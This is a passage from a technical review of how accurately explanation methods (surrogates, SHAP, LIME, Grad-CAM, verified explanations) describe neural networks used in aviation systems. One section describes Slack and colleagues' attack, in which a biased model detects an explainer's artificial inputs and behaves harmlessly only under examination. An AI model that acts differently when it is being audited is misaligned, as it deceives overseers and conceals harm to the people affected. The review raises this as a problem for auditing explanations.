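The surrogate agrees with the system on six of the eight inputs, but its explanation is false. The two disagreements occur in ordinary situations. On a clear day at an airport with worn threshold paint (1, 0, 1), someone who trusted the surrogate would wrongly expect the system to accept the runway. Where hills hide the horizon but the markings are clear (1, 1, 0), they would wrongly expect the system to reject it. Collecting more pictures in the same haze would not reveal either problem.

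If the surrogate matched the system on every possible combination of input values, it would be the same function and so depend on the same inputs. Checking every combination takes eight runs for three binary signals, but more than 10^438 for a picture of 27 by 54 pixels, each either black or white. In practice, engineers measure fidelity on a sample. If two inputs always have the same value in that sample, the surrogate can use one in place of the other without changing its fidelity score.

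Phillips and colleagues draw the same conclusion from work by Lakkaraju and Bastani, who observed that an explanation can mimic a model's predictions and still mislead users. They also cite Aïvodji and colleagues, who exploited this to hide a model's unfairness by approximating the model with a set of readable models that were much fairer.

Naming the right inputs does not show how the program combines them either. The program might multiply E by T, or take the lower of the two. Both methods give the same output on all eight inputs, and "E and T" correctly identifies what mattered in each. They would differ if a later version of the program replaced the yes-or-no signals with scores between 0 and 1 and accepted the runway at a result of 0.7 or above. Two scores of 0.8 would pass if the program took the lower one, but fail if it multiplied them, since the product is 0.64.

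A program could also read H first and then apply the same test to E and T whatever the value of H. A description of its mechanism would have to mention H, even though H never affects the output.

### Dividing the credit: Shapley values

Many explanations of single outputs are feature attributions, which give each input a share of the credit for the output. SHAP, a widely used method, bases these shares on the Shapley value, a game-theory method for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. SHAP treats the inputs as the players and the system's output as the payoff.

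The calculation starts with a number v(S) for every set S of inputs. It is the average output when the inputs in S keep their present values and the others vary. Here the output counts as 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject". The Shapley value of input i is then its average contribution when the inputs join one at a time, taken over every order in which they could join. With n inputs, this is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

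where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. With three inputs, the weight is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when S has one member and 1/3 when S has two.

In the picture where E, T and H are all 1, the system accepts the runway. The values of v depend on how the other inputs vary. One option is to treat all eight combinations as equally likely. Another is to condition on the test data, where T and H always agree. This example assumes that E and T are independent in that data and that each is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

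| Inputs held at 1 | v, all eight inputs equally likely | v, conditioned on the test data |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| E | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| T | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| H | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| E, T | 1 | 1 |
| E, H | 1/2 | 1 |
| T, H | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| E, T, H | 1 | 1 |

In the middle column, adding H to a set never changes v, so φ(H) = 0. For E, the formula gives

φ(E) = 1/3 × 1/4 + 1/6 × 1/2 + 1/6 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 3/8.

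T plays the same part as E and also gets 3/8. In the right-hand column, an observer who knows that H is 1 also knows that T is 1, so H raises the average output in two places. It adds 1/4 when it joins the empty set and 1/2 when it joins E:

φ(H) = 1/3 × 1/4 + 1/6 × 1/2 + 1/6 × 0 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/6.

T now also gets only 1/6, because it shares its credit with H, and E gets 5/12. The shares in each column add up to 3/4, the difference between this output (1) and the average output (1/4). But the second calculation gives credit to an input that the system never reads.

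The arithmetic is correct. Conditioning on the test data measures how much an observer could learn about the output from each signal, and H is informative in hazy weather. Explanation accuracy concerns what the system did, so weighting all eight inputs evenly is better for that purpose. The drawback is that half of those inputs never occur in the test data. The problem is worse with images. LIME, another common attribution method, blacks out patches of a picture to see how the output changes, and a runway with a black patch may be unlike anything in the training set.

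Phillips and colleagues describe a third choice, in which SHAP compares each input with a default value. If the default is 0 for every signal, E and T get 1/2 each and H gets 0. An engineer who reports a Shapley value without saying how the other inputs were handled has therefore left out part of its definition.

### Models that are their own explanation

One way to guarantee accuracy is to use a model that people can read directly, which Phillips and colleagues call self-interpretable. In a decision tree, each branching point tests an input, and the result determines the next test. A rule list is a series of if-then rules, and the model applies the first one that fits. The runway check, "if E and T, accept; otherwise reject", is a very short rule list. A reader can follow any input through such a model and see how it produces the output. The model completely describes its own mechanism,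 so there is no separate explanation method that might go wrong.

This guarantee holds only if the readable model is the one that runs. A decision tree that an engineer fits to a neural network afterwards is a surrogate, and it can fail as "E and H" did. The model also has to be small enough for a person to understand. A tree with 50,000 branches describes its own computation perfectly, but no one could hold it in mind. According to Phillips and colleagues, Lipton uses the term simulatability for models that a person can grasp as a whole.

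Rudin has argued that developers should avoid closed-box models for high-stakes decisions unless they can prove that no interpretable model is equally accurate. Phillips and colleagues report that she thinks an interpretable model can often be used with no loss of accuracy. Some researchers disagree and hold that interpretable models are bound to be less accurate. Rudin's rule suits certification in one respect, since the applicant already has to show that a design is safe. But hardly anyone could prove that an equally accurate interpretable model does not exist. A manufacturer could more realistically show that it had tried several interpretable models and that they did worse.

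For the runway finder, that would probably be easy. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper on certification by engineers from Airbus, Thales and other companies, describes linear models as easy to interpret but poor on complex problems or those with very many inputs. It rates combinations of many trees as inefficient on data such as images, and neural networks as effective on data with many inputs. These are brief entries in an overview, not experimental results, but they agree with how images behave. An engineer can judge a condition such as "oil temperature above 120 degrees", but not "pixel 40,312 brighter than 0.6", because a pixel's brightness means nothing on its own and the pixel shows a different piece of ground as soon as the aircraft banks.

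Vidot and colleagues argue that engineers cannot write down every way a runway may look. If so, there may be no readable set of rules for an algorithm to find. An algorithm could instead compare each new picture with stored examples and show the pilot the closest match. Delseny and colleagues note that such models need a measure of distance between inputs, which can be hard to define when there are many inputs.

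Rudin claims only that interpretable models do as well as black-box models in many cases, so none of this refutes her. Her argument is strongest for aviation systems with a few meaningful inputs, such as an engine monitor that reads temperatures and pressures. Designers can also combine the two approaches, as in the runway check, where a readable rule makes the final decision. That rule explains exactly how E and T led to acceptance. If a neural network produced E and T, the rule does not explain how it did so.

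### Explanations with a proof

The other approach keeps the neural network and proves mathematically that a certain set of inputs is enough to determine the output, whatever values the other inputs take. Researchers call such a set an abductive explanation.

Let f be the network and x the input. A set A of input features is an explanation if f(x′) = f(x) for every input x′ that matches x on A and differs from x elsewhere by at most a chosen amount, ε. If the output is a number rather than a category, it may change by up to a small tolerance, δ. The explanation is minimal if removing any single feature from A breaks the guarantee. Without the minimality condition, the whole picture would always count as an explanation.

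In the runway check, each signal may switch freely between 0 and 1. Start from E = T = H = 1.

1. Let H vary while E and T stay at 1. The system still accepts, so H does not belong in the explanation.
2. Let E vary along with H. The system rejects when E is 0, so E stays.
3. Let T vary along with H. The system rejects when T is 0, so T stays.

The result is {E, T}. The surrogate's reason, {E, H}, fails the test, because T could change to 0 and reverse the output.

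An output can have more than one minimal explanation. When E and T are both 0, either {E} or {T} alone is enough to guarantee rejection, and the procedure returns whichever of the two it tests last. Minimal explanations can also differ in size, and finding the smallest usually takes too much computation.

The guarantee also depends on which inputs the proof covers. If an engineer allowed only combinations that occur in the test data, T would always follow H, and {E, H} would count as a minimal explanation. The same problem gave H a share of the Shapley credit. Proofs about images usually avoid it by letting each pixel vary independently, but they then also cover images that no camera would take.

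### Taxiing by camera

Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) applied this idea to neural networks that process images, including one for aircraft. Their program, *VeriX*, works through the pixels much as in the three steps above. It ranks the pixels by how much changing each one affects the output and starts with the least influential, which tends to produce smaller explanations. For each pixel, it calls a verifier, software that can prove or disprove statements about a neural network. VeriX releases the pixel if the verifier proves that the output holds while this pixel and all those already released vary by up to ε. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the pixel stays in the explanation.

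The aircraft images come from TaxiNet, a dataset for systems that use a camera on an aircraft's right wing to keep it on the taxiway. Software crops each photograph to the taxiway and reduces it to 27 by 54 greyscale pixels, 1,458 in all. A small network uses these pixels to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline, with an average error of about 0.8 metres. For one image, the true distance was 3.94 metres and the network estimated 3.91.

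With ε at 5%, the explanations included the centreline and the outline of the more distant line, as one might hope. Some also included an area at the bottom centre of the picture. Wu and colleagues explain that the network has to register where the centreline is absent as well as where it is present. They found the same pattern with handwritten digits, where identifying a "2" depended partly on blank areas that ruled out a "0" or a "3". A method that detected only prominent shapes could miss these areas.

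The proof covers only changes to pixels outside the explanation, while the pixels inside keep exactly their original values. A change in the light alters both, so the proof does not support Wu and colleagues' suggestion that modest changes, such as different brightness in different weather, will not compromise taxiing.

They report run times for TaxiNet but no explanation sizes. With ε at 3%, one explanation took an average of 115 seconds for a small network and 387 seconds for a larger one of the same type. For a convolutional network, a type commonly used for images, it took 8,815 seconds, or nearly two and a half hours. A developer or an accident investigator could still use the method, but it would be too slow for a cockpit display that has to keep up with the camera.

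On two standard image collections, VeriX's explanations averaged 181 of 784 pixels for handwritten digits and 357 of 1,024 for traffic signs. Anchors, an older method that selects whole segments of a picture without a proof, produced larger explanations but took 13 to 26 seconds, compared with 175 to 854 for VeriX. Wu and colleagues then overlaid parts of other images on the Anchors explanations, up to 1,000 times each. The output stayed the same throughout for only 37 of 100 digit explanations and 15 of 100 traffic-sign explanations. This comparison somewhat favors VeriX, because its own guarantee covers only small changes of 5% for the digits and 0.5% for the signs.

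### Larger networks

Computing time is the main obstacle to wider use. VeriX may need one proof for every pixel, and each proof becomes harder as the network grows. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces VeriX+, which tests pixels in batches and splits a batch only when its proof fails. VeriX+ cut the time for handwritten digits by as much as 90%. A better ranking of the pixels made the traffic-sign explanations up to 38% smaller.

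*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) simplifies the network instead. The method starts with a much smaller version of the network and restores detail where the proof requires it. The explanations are still provably sufficient for the original network, and a user who stops early gets one that is sufficient but longer than necessary. Proofs about an ordinary surrogate, by contrast, may not hold for the original.

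Several developers of the most recent of these methods work at Airbus. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) aims to release many pixels at once. This is risky because two inputs that are irrelevant separately may matter together. If the runway check accepted a runway when either E or T was 1, each signal could vary without changing the result while the other stayed at 1, but the result could change if both varied.

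Their method therefore calculates an upper limit on how far any wrong answer could overtake the right one. The limit is b + c₁ + c₂ + …, where b is the starting margin, which is negative while the right answer is safely ahead, and each c is the most that one released pixel could add. If the total is at most zero for every wrong answer, all the released pixels can vary together. The method then calculates tighter limits and tries to release more pixels.

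On a convolutional network for traffic signs, this produced explanations averaging 322 pixels in 7.4 seconds, compared with 338 pixels in 185 seconds for VeriX+. But the faster explanations are not proven to be minimal, and adding the exact final step raised the time to 138 seconds. Boumazouza and colleagues describe their explanations as consistently smaller, but on a second traffic-sign network the average rose from 313 pixels to 333.

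The paper also tests a deeper network that classifies colour photographs of everyday objects, each 32 by 32 pixels. Exact methods ran out of time or memory. The new method finished on every picture, but its main step took about 32 minutes per picture on a data-centre processor. That step released an average of 476 of the 1,024 pixels from the explanation, while the complete procedure released 241. The later steps should only release more pixels, and the paper does not explain why the figure for the complete procedure is lower. The two averages may cover different sets of pictures. By either count, more than half the pixels remained in the explanation, and a runway camera may deliver a thousand times as many pixels as these pictures contain.

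### What brevity costs

An accurate explanation that leaves out much of the relevant information is not very useful to a reader. Gilpin and colleagues, whose work Phillips and colleagues review, allow designers to give up some completeness for readability, provided that this does not hide a system's key limitations.

Fidelity is a poor guide to whether an explanation is incomplete or false. Suppose a designer shortens "E and T" to "E". The new rule, "accept if the edge lines are visible", leaves out a condition, but the signal it names is one the system uses. It agrees with the system on six of the eight inputs, exactly as "E and H" does. In the test data, however, it agrees with the system only three times in four, while "E and H" always does. A designer choosing the best one- or two-signal explanation by fidelity on this data could therefore prefer "E and H", even though it gives a false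 reason.

The shortened version would be safer if it were limited to "the system would not have accepted this runway without the edge lines". That is true and does not suggest that edge lines are enough.

Formal methods make the tradeoff between a short explanation and a strong guarantee easier to see. A smaller ε limits the guarantee to smaller pixel changes, so fewer pixels can affect the output and the explanation shrinks. For a handwritten "0", Wu and colleagues found that with ε at 1% every pixel became irrelevant and the explanation was empty. An engineer could shorten almost any explanation this way, so its size means little unless ε is also reported. Other researchers accept a guarantee that holds only with high probability, which can also make the explanation smaller.

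More computation can shorten an explanation without making it less accurate. When Wu and colleagues ran their method, VeriX, with a faster verifier that sometimes fails to reach an answer, the average explanation for handwritten digits grew from 181 pixels to 331, because VeriX keeps every pixel it cannot prove irrelevant. The longer explanations were just as accurate. Wu and colleagues suggest that size might be a rough guide to how trustworthy an explanation is, but all the explanations are backed by the same kind of proof, so size is better evidence of how easy they are to read.

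### Explanations that leave out the mechanism

A counterfactual explanation avoids much of this difficulty because it describes only the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a traveller who would have caught the train if they had reached the platform 15 minutes earlier. This explanation is true and useful to the traveller, even though it does not describe how the railway sets its timetable.

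Writing about automated decisions under European data protection law, Wachter and colleagues argue that counterfactual explanations are sufficient even though they need not reveal a system's inner workings. Not revealing them also protects a company's trade secrets. Their position conflicts with explanation accuracy only if accuracy means describing the mechanism. A correct counterfactual identifies an input that affected the output, which is close to what NIST calls a "reason" for the output.

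A counterfactual explanation is also easy to check. Suppose the runway check rejects a picture with E = 1, T = 0 and H = 0. One run with T changed to 1 confirms the explanation "it would have accepted the runway if the threshold markings had been visible". An analyst relying on the "E and H" surrogate would have said that the check would accept the runway if the horizon had been visible, and one run with H changed to 1 would show that this is false. No comparable test exists for an overlay that only colours part of a picture.

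The formal methods produce counterfactuals as a by-product. Whenever the verifier shows that VeriX must keep a pixel, it does so by finding an altered picture with a different output. In a photograph, the smallest change that reverses the output may be slight brightness changes scattered across hundreds of pixels. "The system would have rejected this runway if these 300 pixels had been 2% darker" could be accurate but uninformative to a pilot. A useful counterfactual needs a change that people recognise, such as missing paint or a lower sun, and someone has to produce a realistic picture of that change.

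A counterfactual also describes only one change that would lead to a different output. That may be all an applicant refused a loan wants, but a certification authority looking for unintended behaviour needs to know about the changes nobody has tried. For example, the confirmed counterfactual about the threshold markings would still be true if the program also accepted any straight road with a white bar across it.

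## How do approximate explanation methods fare when their accuracy is tested?

Proofs about neural networks are still too slow for most camera systems, so most aviation studies explain a finished model with approximate post-hoc methods, the best known being LIME, Grad-CAM and SHAP. *The Role of XAI in Transforming Aeronautics and Aerospace Systems* (Cantero, Galafate and colleagues, 2024) reviews where engineers use them: LIME and SHAP for networks that monitor aircraft health, LIME for anomalies in spacecraft telemetry, and Grad-CAM for satellite images. The review also lists nine properties by which researchers judge whether a model is explainable, from trustworthiness to privacy awareness, but the list does not include explanation accuracy.

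### How LIME works

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations, fits a small surrogate to a model's behaviour around a single input. For a picture, it takes five steps:

1. Divide the picture into patches of similar colour, called superpixels.
2. Make many copies of the picture, each with a random selection of patches blacked out.
3. Run the network on every copy and record its score.
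4. Give more weight to copies that closely resemble the original.
5. Fit a simple formula, usually a weighted sum, that predicts the score from which patches are visible. The weight of each patch is its share of the explanation.

Suppose the runway finder gives a confidence of 0.9 if either the threshold stripes or a road beside the runway is visible, and 0.1 if neither is. The sky makes no difference. If LIME weights every copy equally, it fits the formula 0.3 + 0.4 × stripes + 0.4 × road, where each patch counts as 1 if visible and 0 if not.

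| Stripes | Road | Network's score | LIME's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| visible | visible | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| visible | hidden | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| hidden | visible | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| hidden | hidden | 0.1 | 0.3 |

This would alert an engineer to the road, the most important thing to know. But equal shares suggest that the network would lose half its evidence without the road, when in fact the score would not change. The shares also depend heavily on the weighting in step 4. If LIME ignored the copies in which both patches are black, every remaining score would be 0.9 and both shares would be zero.

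LIME was built for classifiers, which give one answer for a whole image, but a detector may find several objects at once. *Det-LIME* (2026), a study of seal counting from drone images, points out that the usual tools mix together the evidence for different animals. Its adapted method tracks each detection separately across the altered copies of the image and gives more weight to regions near the detected object. A runway detector has the same difficulty at an airport with parallel runways.

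Favouring regions near the object makes the result tidier but could hide a fault. If a detector relies on something far from the object, such as the road, a method that gives less weight to distant regions will tend to miss it.

### How Grad-CAM works

Grad-CAM uses the inside of the network and needs only one run, whereas methods that only query a detector may need between 1,000 and 5,000. It applies to convolutional networks, which slide small filters over a picture. Each filter produces a feature map, a coarse grid recording how strongly one visual pattern appears at each place. The method then works as follows:

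1. Choose the output to explain, such as the runway confidence y.
2. For every cell of every feature map in the last convolutional layer, calculate the gradient, which is how fast y would rise if that cell's value rose.
3. Average the gradients over each map k to get a single weight, α(k).
4. Multiply each map A(k) by its weight, add the maps together, and set negative totals to zero.
5. Stretch the grid to the size of the picture and colour it.

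*Data-Driven Insights into Jet Turbulence* (2025) adapts the method to fluid flow and writes step 4 as L = ReLU(Σ α(k) A(k)), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

The averaging in step 3 can make Grad-CAM colour the wrong place. For example, a feature map might have two cells, one over the stripes and one over the sky, each with a value of 1. If the gradient is +0.8 over the stripes and −0.2 over the sky, the average is 0.3, so Grad-CAM colours both cells equally, even though a stronger signal over the sky would have lowered the confidence.

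The grid is also coarse. If the last layer has 7 by 7 cells and the picture is 224 pixels wide, each cell is 32 pixels wide. Valentin, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, note that a runway several kilometres away may be less than ten pixels wide. At that distance the stripes and the road could share a cell, and an engineer could not tell from the coloured grid which of them mattered. Grad-CAM may also fail to highlight each of several similar objects accurately, according to *Explainable AI for Earth Observation* (2023). About 64% of the images Valentin and colleagues used come from airports with parallel runways, so this problem would be common.

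### Deleting the highlighted pixels

Phillips and colleagues describe how Samek and colleagues tested saliency maps by deleting pixels step by step, starting with those the map ranked highest, and measuring how far the classification score moved. If the highlighted pixels drove the output, deleting them should change it. An insertion test instead starts from a blank input, restores the highest-ranked parts first, and measures how quickly the original output returns.

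Deletion tests take little computation and use the same model that will be used in flight, but they can mislead. In the runway example, blacking out the stripes leaves the score at 0.9 because the road is still there, and the score falls only when both are removed. A tester who blacked out only the stripes would wrongly conclude that they were irrelevant.

The altered pictures also cause a problem here, as they do for LIME. The score may fall because a black rectangle interfered with the network, not because the deletion removed important evidence. Filling the gap with grey or a blur may give a different result. At a minimum, the tester needs to delete the same number of random pixels for comparison.

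The result of a deletion test on a runway finder also depends on which output the tester measures. A test that recorded only confidence would miss the marks moving sideways onto the road if the confidence stayed at 0.9.

### Retraining after the deletion

Hooker and colleagues tried to avoid testing a network on unfamiliar kinds of pictures. They deleted the highest-ranked pixels throughout the training and test sets, trained a new network on the altered pictures, and measured how much less accurate it was than the original. Because the new network had been trained on pictures with missing pixels, any drop in accuracy had to come from the missing information.

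The results, published in 2019, were poor for the methods of the time. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, a network retrained with a random 90% of the pixels removed still classified 63.5% of pictures correctly, compared with 76.7% for the original. Several popular methods, including Integrated Gradients, did no better than random choice at finding the pixels whose removal would reduce accuracy. Some methods that combined many noisy maps did much better. These older results are for image classifiers and don't measure how well explanation methods work on a current runway detector.

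Because the test retrains the network, it also measures which information the task needs, whereas an authority would ask about explanation accuracy, which concerns the information one particular model used. If the original runway finder relied only on the stripes, a network retrained without them might learn to use the road and do just as well. The explanation "stripes" would then fail the test even though it was true of the original.

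Testing an explanation by deleting pixels and retraining the network is less reliable for detectors, because deleting a runway's pixels can leave a runway-shaped hole that the retrained network can learn to find.

*A model agnostic eXplainable AI based fuzzy framework* (2025) used SHAP to choose which engine variables an operator should monitor, and reports similar maintenance groupings with 70% less data. This is good evidence that the chosen variables carry enough information for this task, but it does little to show that SHAP correctly described the original model. Engine readings often move together, so a different selection might have worked as well.

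### Randomising the weights

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a simpler check in 2018. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and redrew the saliency map after each step. Randomizing all the weights erases everything the network learned, so an explanation of that learning should change completely.

Changing the network's weights hardly affected some maps. Guided backpropagation, a method known for its sharp pictures, still showed the outlines of objects after the network could no longer recognise them. It was working largely as an edge detector. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM did respond to the change.

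Such a method would produce an especially convincing overlay on a runway, because a runway consists mostly of straight, high-contrast edges. An engineer could detect this problem in an afternoon. But passing the test is little evidence that a map is accurate, because a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels, as in the example where Grad-CAM highlighted the sky.

### The infidelity measure

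Yeh and colleagues turned the idea behind deletion into a single number in 2019. An attribution makes an implicit prediction: if a change I removes certain parts of the input x, the output f should fall by the sum of the shares of those parts. Infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction over many changes:

INFD(Φ, f, x) = E[ ( I·Φ − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) )² ]

Here Φ is the list of shares, I·Φ is the predicted fall, and E is the average over whatever changes the tester chooses. A lower number is better.

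In the runway example, the tester can hide neither patch, only the stripes, only the road, or both patches. LIME predicts that hiding only the stripes will lower the score by 0.4, but the score does not change, so the squared error is 0.16. The table gives the average squared error over all four cases, then the average over just the cases where the tester hides one patch.

| Explanation | Share of stripes | Share of road | Infidelity, all four cases | Infidelity, one patch at a time |
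|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| "Only the stripes matter" | 0.8 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| "Neither matters" | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Lowest score over all four cases | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

No set of shares reaches zero infidelity over all four cases, because a sum cannot express "either patch is enough". If the tester hides only one patch at a time, the false explanation that neither patch matters gets a perfect score. An infidelity figure in a certification file would therefore need a description of the image changes used to compute it. For a runway finder, realistic changes such as worn paint or a parked vehicle would be more informative than black squares.

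### Four tests on an engine model

One of the most thorough recent aviation examples comes from predictive maintenance. *Do RUL explanations hold up?* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) trained networks to predict a jet engine's remaining useful life (RUL), the number of flight cycles before it fails. The data come from C-MAPSS, a NASA simulation of turbofan engines. Each input is a grid of sensor readings over 30 cycles, and the predictions run up to 125 cycles.

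The comparison covered three kinds of explanation. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to each reading along a path from a baseline input to the real one. Occlusion replaces small groups of readings with zero and records the change in the prediction. The third kind uses attention weights, the numbers that determine how much each time step contributes to the next layer in a type of network called a transformer.

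| Result on 40 test engines | Integrated Gradients | Occlusion | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in prediction after deleting the top 20% of readings, in cycles | 35.8 | 35.3 | 12.6 |
| Distance from the original prediction with only the top 20% restored, in cycles | 11.7 | 10.7 | 39.1 |
| Agreement of the ranking after adding 5% noise (1 = identical) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Agreement between two separately trained networks | 0.63 | 0.56 | not measured |

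Nguyen and colleagues conclude that Integrated Gradients and occlusion are suitable for a maintenance engineer's report, but attention weights are not. The noise result is probably the most useful for a regulator. All three methods looked almost perfectly stable, including the one that scored worst on the deletion test, so a heatmap that barely changes when sensor readings are noisy may still be inaccurate.

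The comparison has weaknesses. Attention was measured on the transformer and the other two methods on a different network, so part of the gap may come from the networks. Attention could also pick out only a moment in time, not a sensor. The deletion test sets readings to zero, which is what occlusion does and is also the baseline used for Integrated Gradients, so both methods have an advantage. The paper does not report what happens after deleting a random 20%.

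Moderate agreement between the explanations of two trained networks is also hard to interpret, because the networks may have learned to use different sensors, in which case accurate explanations should differ. Whatever the cause, certifiers cannot assume that an explanation approved for one version of an engine monitor also applies to a retrained version.

On the two versions of the data with six operating conditions, occlusion moved the prediction further than Integrated Gradients did, by 61 cycles versus 42 on one and 52 versus 35 on the other. Each result comes from one network and 20 engines. Nguyen and colleagues say that nothing in the study certifies a model for use on an aircraft. They sensibly propose that anyone who files a heatmap should also file its deletion curve.

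Earlier work on the same simulation used a much weaker standard. According to the survey *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (2024), Protopapadakis and colleagues applied LIME to a network that predicts engine life and found that the features LIME identified as important matched the physical fault. This match supports the network if LIME is accurate, but it does not test LIME's accuracy.

Better scores on such tests may not make explanations more useful either. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) compared standard metrics for Shapley explanations with 3,735 records of people making decisions with AI help and found that the metrics did not match how well people decided.

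### A model that behaves differently under examination

Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 how to exploit LIME's altered copies to hide a model's bias, and their attack also worked on SHAP. They started with a classifier that was biased by design, for example one that based its decisions only on race. They then trained a second model to distinguish real inputs from the artificial ones an explainer sends. Real inputs went to the biased classifier, and artificial inputs went to a harmless one that used an irrelevant feature. Since the explainer learns mainly from artificial inputs, it reported the irrelevant feature, while every real person still received the biased decision.

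A manufacturer of runway finders has little reason to do this on purpose, but a careful design could produce the same effect by accident. The input monitor that EASA asks for should reject a picture with black patches. If an engineer runs LIME on the complete system, many of LIME's altered copies will trigger the monitor, and the explanation will describe why the monitor rejects pictures instead of how the network finds a runway. To explain the network, the engineer has to bypass the monitor and query the network alone.

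### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau and colleagues proved in 2024 that a large family of attribution methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can do no better than random guessing at some basic questions about a model. Better sampling would not remove this limit. The family consists of methods that are both complete, meaning that the attributions for all the inputs add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output, and linear, meaning that the attribution for the sum of two models is the sum of their attributions.

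To see why, suppose the only input is the brightness of the threshold paint, now at 0.6, with a baseline of 0. Two networks both give a confidence of 0.3 at the baseline and 0.9 at the present brightness. In network A, confidence keeps rising through 0.6, while in network B it peaks at 0.5 and is falling by 0.6. Completeness forces Integrated Gradients to give brightness a share of 0.6 in both cases, equal to the increase in confidence from the baseline. Someone who sees only that share cannot tell whether slightly brighter paint would raise or lower the confidence.

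The theorems extend this to many inputs. They assume that the model could be any function in a rich class, which ordinary neural networks easily satisfy. They cover questions such as whether a small change in a feature would raise the output, or whether the model uses a feature at all.

These are worst-case results, so they do not prove that SHAP misleads on any particular runway finder. They also do not apply if an engineer knows that the model is simple. In a linear model, for instance, the share shows the direction of the effect. Nor do the results rule out the direct approach that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, which is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then run the model repeatedly to find out. For example, an engineer can test whether brighter paint lowers the model's confidence by brightening the paint in a set of pictures and comparing the model's confidence before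 and after. The answer holds only for those pictures, but it does not depend on an attribution being right.

### Runway detection: reading the network's own weights

Valentin and colleagues used mechanistic interpretability instead of attribution maps to study a network that locates the four corners of a runway. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out a network's computation from its internal numbers. Their network divides a picture into 256 patches and describes each one with 384 numbers. They broke these descriptions down into 512 recurring features. Using eight features per patch, they reproduced more than 90% of the variation in the descriptions.

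They then sorted the features by how evenly each one appears across the four sources of their pictures. These sources, which include a flight simulator and satellite maps, show the same task in different styles. They called features that appear about equally often in all four "contentful" and features concentrated in some of them "stylistic". They split the features at the median, so half fall in each group.

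Finally, Valentin and colleagues gave each feature a reliance score by multiplying how strongly the network's last layer responds to it by how strongly it is present on average. Contentful features accounted for about 82% of the total. They take this as evidence that the network relies mostly on the structure of runways and not on the look of a particular image source.

This is closer to the mechanism than an overlay, because the score uses the weights that produce the answer. But it does not show what the network relies on. A road beside the runway would appear in satellite pictures from every source and could count as contentful, so the 82% might include the fault that an explanation should reveal. The last layer also compares patches with one another, so a feature that is equally strong on every patch cancels out and does not affect the answer, yet it could earn a high score. The experiments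 do not include the obvious check of removing the stylistic features and measuring how far the corners move.

A comparison within the study is another reason for caution. Valentin and colleagues trained a second network from scratch. Contentful features made up 80% of its reliance, but its median error was 3.2 pixels, compared with the first network's 1.9. They acknowledge that the score cannot explain the difference.

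Their design contains a good test of explanation accuracy, which they did not use. At airports with parallel runways, they paint a small coloured block in the corner of the picture to tell the network which runway to find: red for left, blue for right, green for centre. The network cannot reliably choose the correct runway without this block. Any accurate explanation of the choice must therefore include the block, and an engineer could reject a method whose overlay did not highlight it. They excluded the block from their analysis so that no feature would represent it.

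### Air traffic control: charts, flags and logs

Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, trained a program to steer one simulated aircraft around a circular no-fly zone. At every step, the program can turn five degrees left or right or hold its heading. A neural network estimates a value for each action, and the program takes the one with the highest value. To explain the choice, the researchers calculated the gradient of that value with respect to each of six inputs and drew the results as bar charts.

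In the example flight, the bars for the position of the no-fly zone were tallest as the aircraft passed close to it, and the bar for the distance to the target was tallest later. Mehmeti and colleagues interpreted this as a shift from safety to reaching the goal. One would hope to find such a shift, but they did not test whether their interpretation was true.

There are good reasons to doubt the chart's explanation. The no-fly zone seems to have stayed in the same place throughout training. If so, the gradient for its position describes a change that the network had no chance to learn about. The chart also explains the value of the best action, not the choice between actions, so an input that raised all three values equally would get a tall bar without affecting the turn. Moving the zone five miles and seeing whether the aircraft's path changed would have been a way to check the explanation.

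Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) argue in *Explainable AI*, a general essay on science and engineering, that saliency maps can create a false sense of understanding and that words such as "attending" can obscure what a model computes. They want researchers to validate explanations with measures of faithfulness and stability.

Other air traffic studies have asked controllers for their views. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), controllers watched two programs manage a simulated sector and commented on displays that showed which aircraft each program considered relevant. They found one program too cautious. It had flagged an aircraft because another was catching up with it at only 12 knots, which they considered negligible. This was useful feedback on the program's decisions, but it did not establish whether the flagged aircraft were the ones that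 determined its instructions. An expert cannot tell that from watching the display.

A program that plans by explicit steps can offer a record of those steps, which is better than an approximate explanation. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes an agent called Mallard that records each conflict it detects, how it classified the conflict, which strategy it selected from a ranked library, and how the plan changed. Controllers can replay the record. If the software writes the log as it carries out each step, the log is accurate by design, like a rule list that runs as written. The log could still be incomplete, but a reviewer can check this in the code.

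### Pictures that look right

Studies of object detection from drones and spacecraft tend to judge saliency maps by eye. *FireRescue* (2025) compared an improved network for finding fire engines in drone images with an older one. The improved network's Grad-CAM maps highlighted the vehicles, including partly hidden ones, while the older network's maps showed almost nothing where it had missed a vehicle. The study treats this as confirmation that its new module directs the network to the right targets, but it did not test the maps' accuracy. A faint map where the network missed a vehicle may show only that it detected nothing there.

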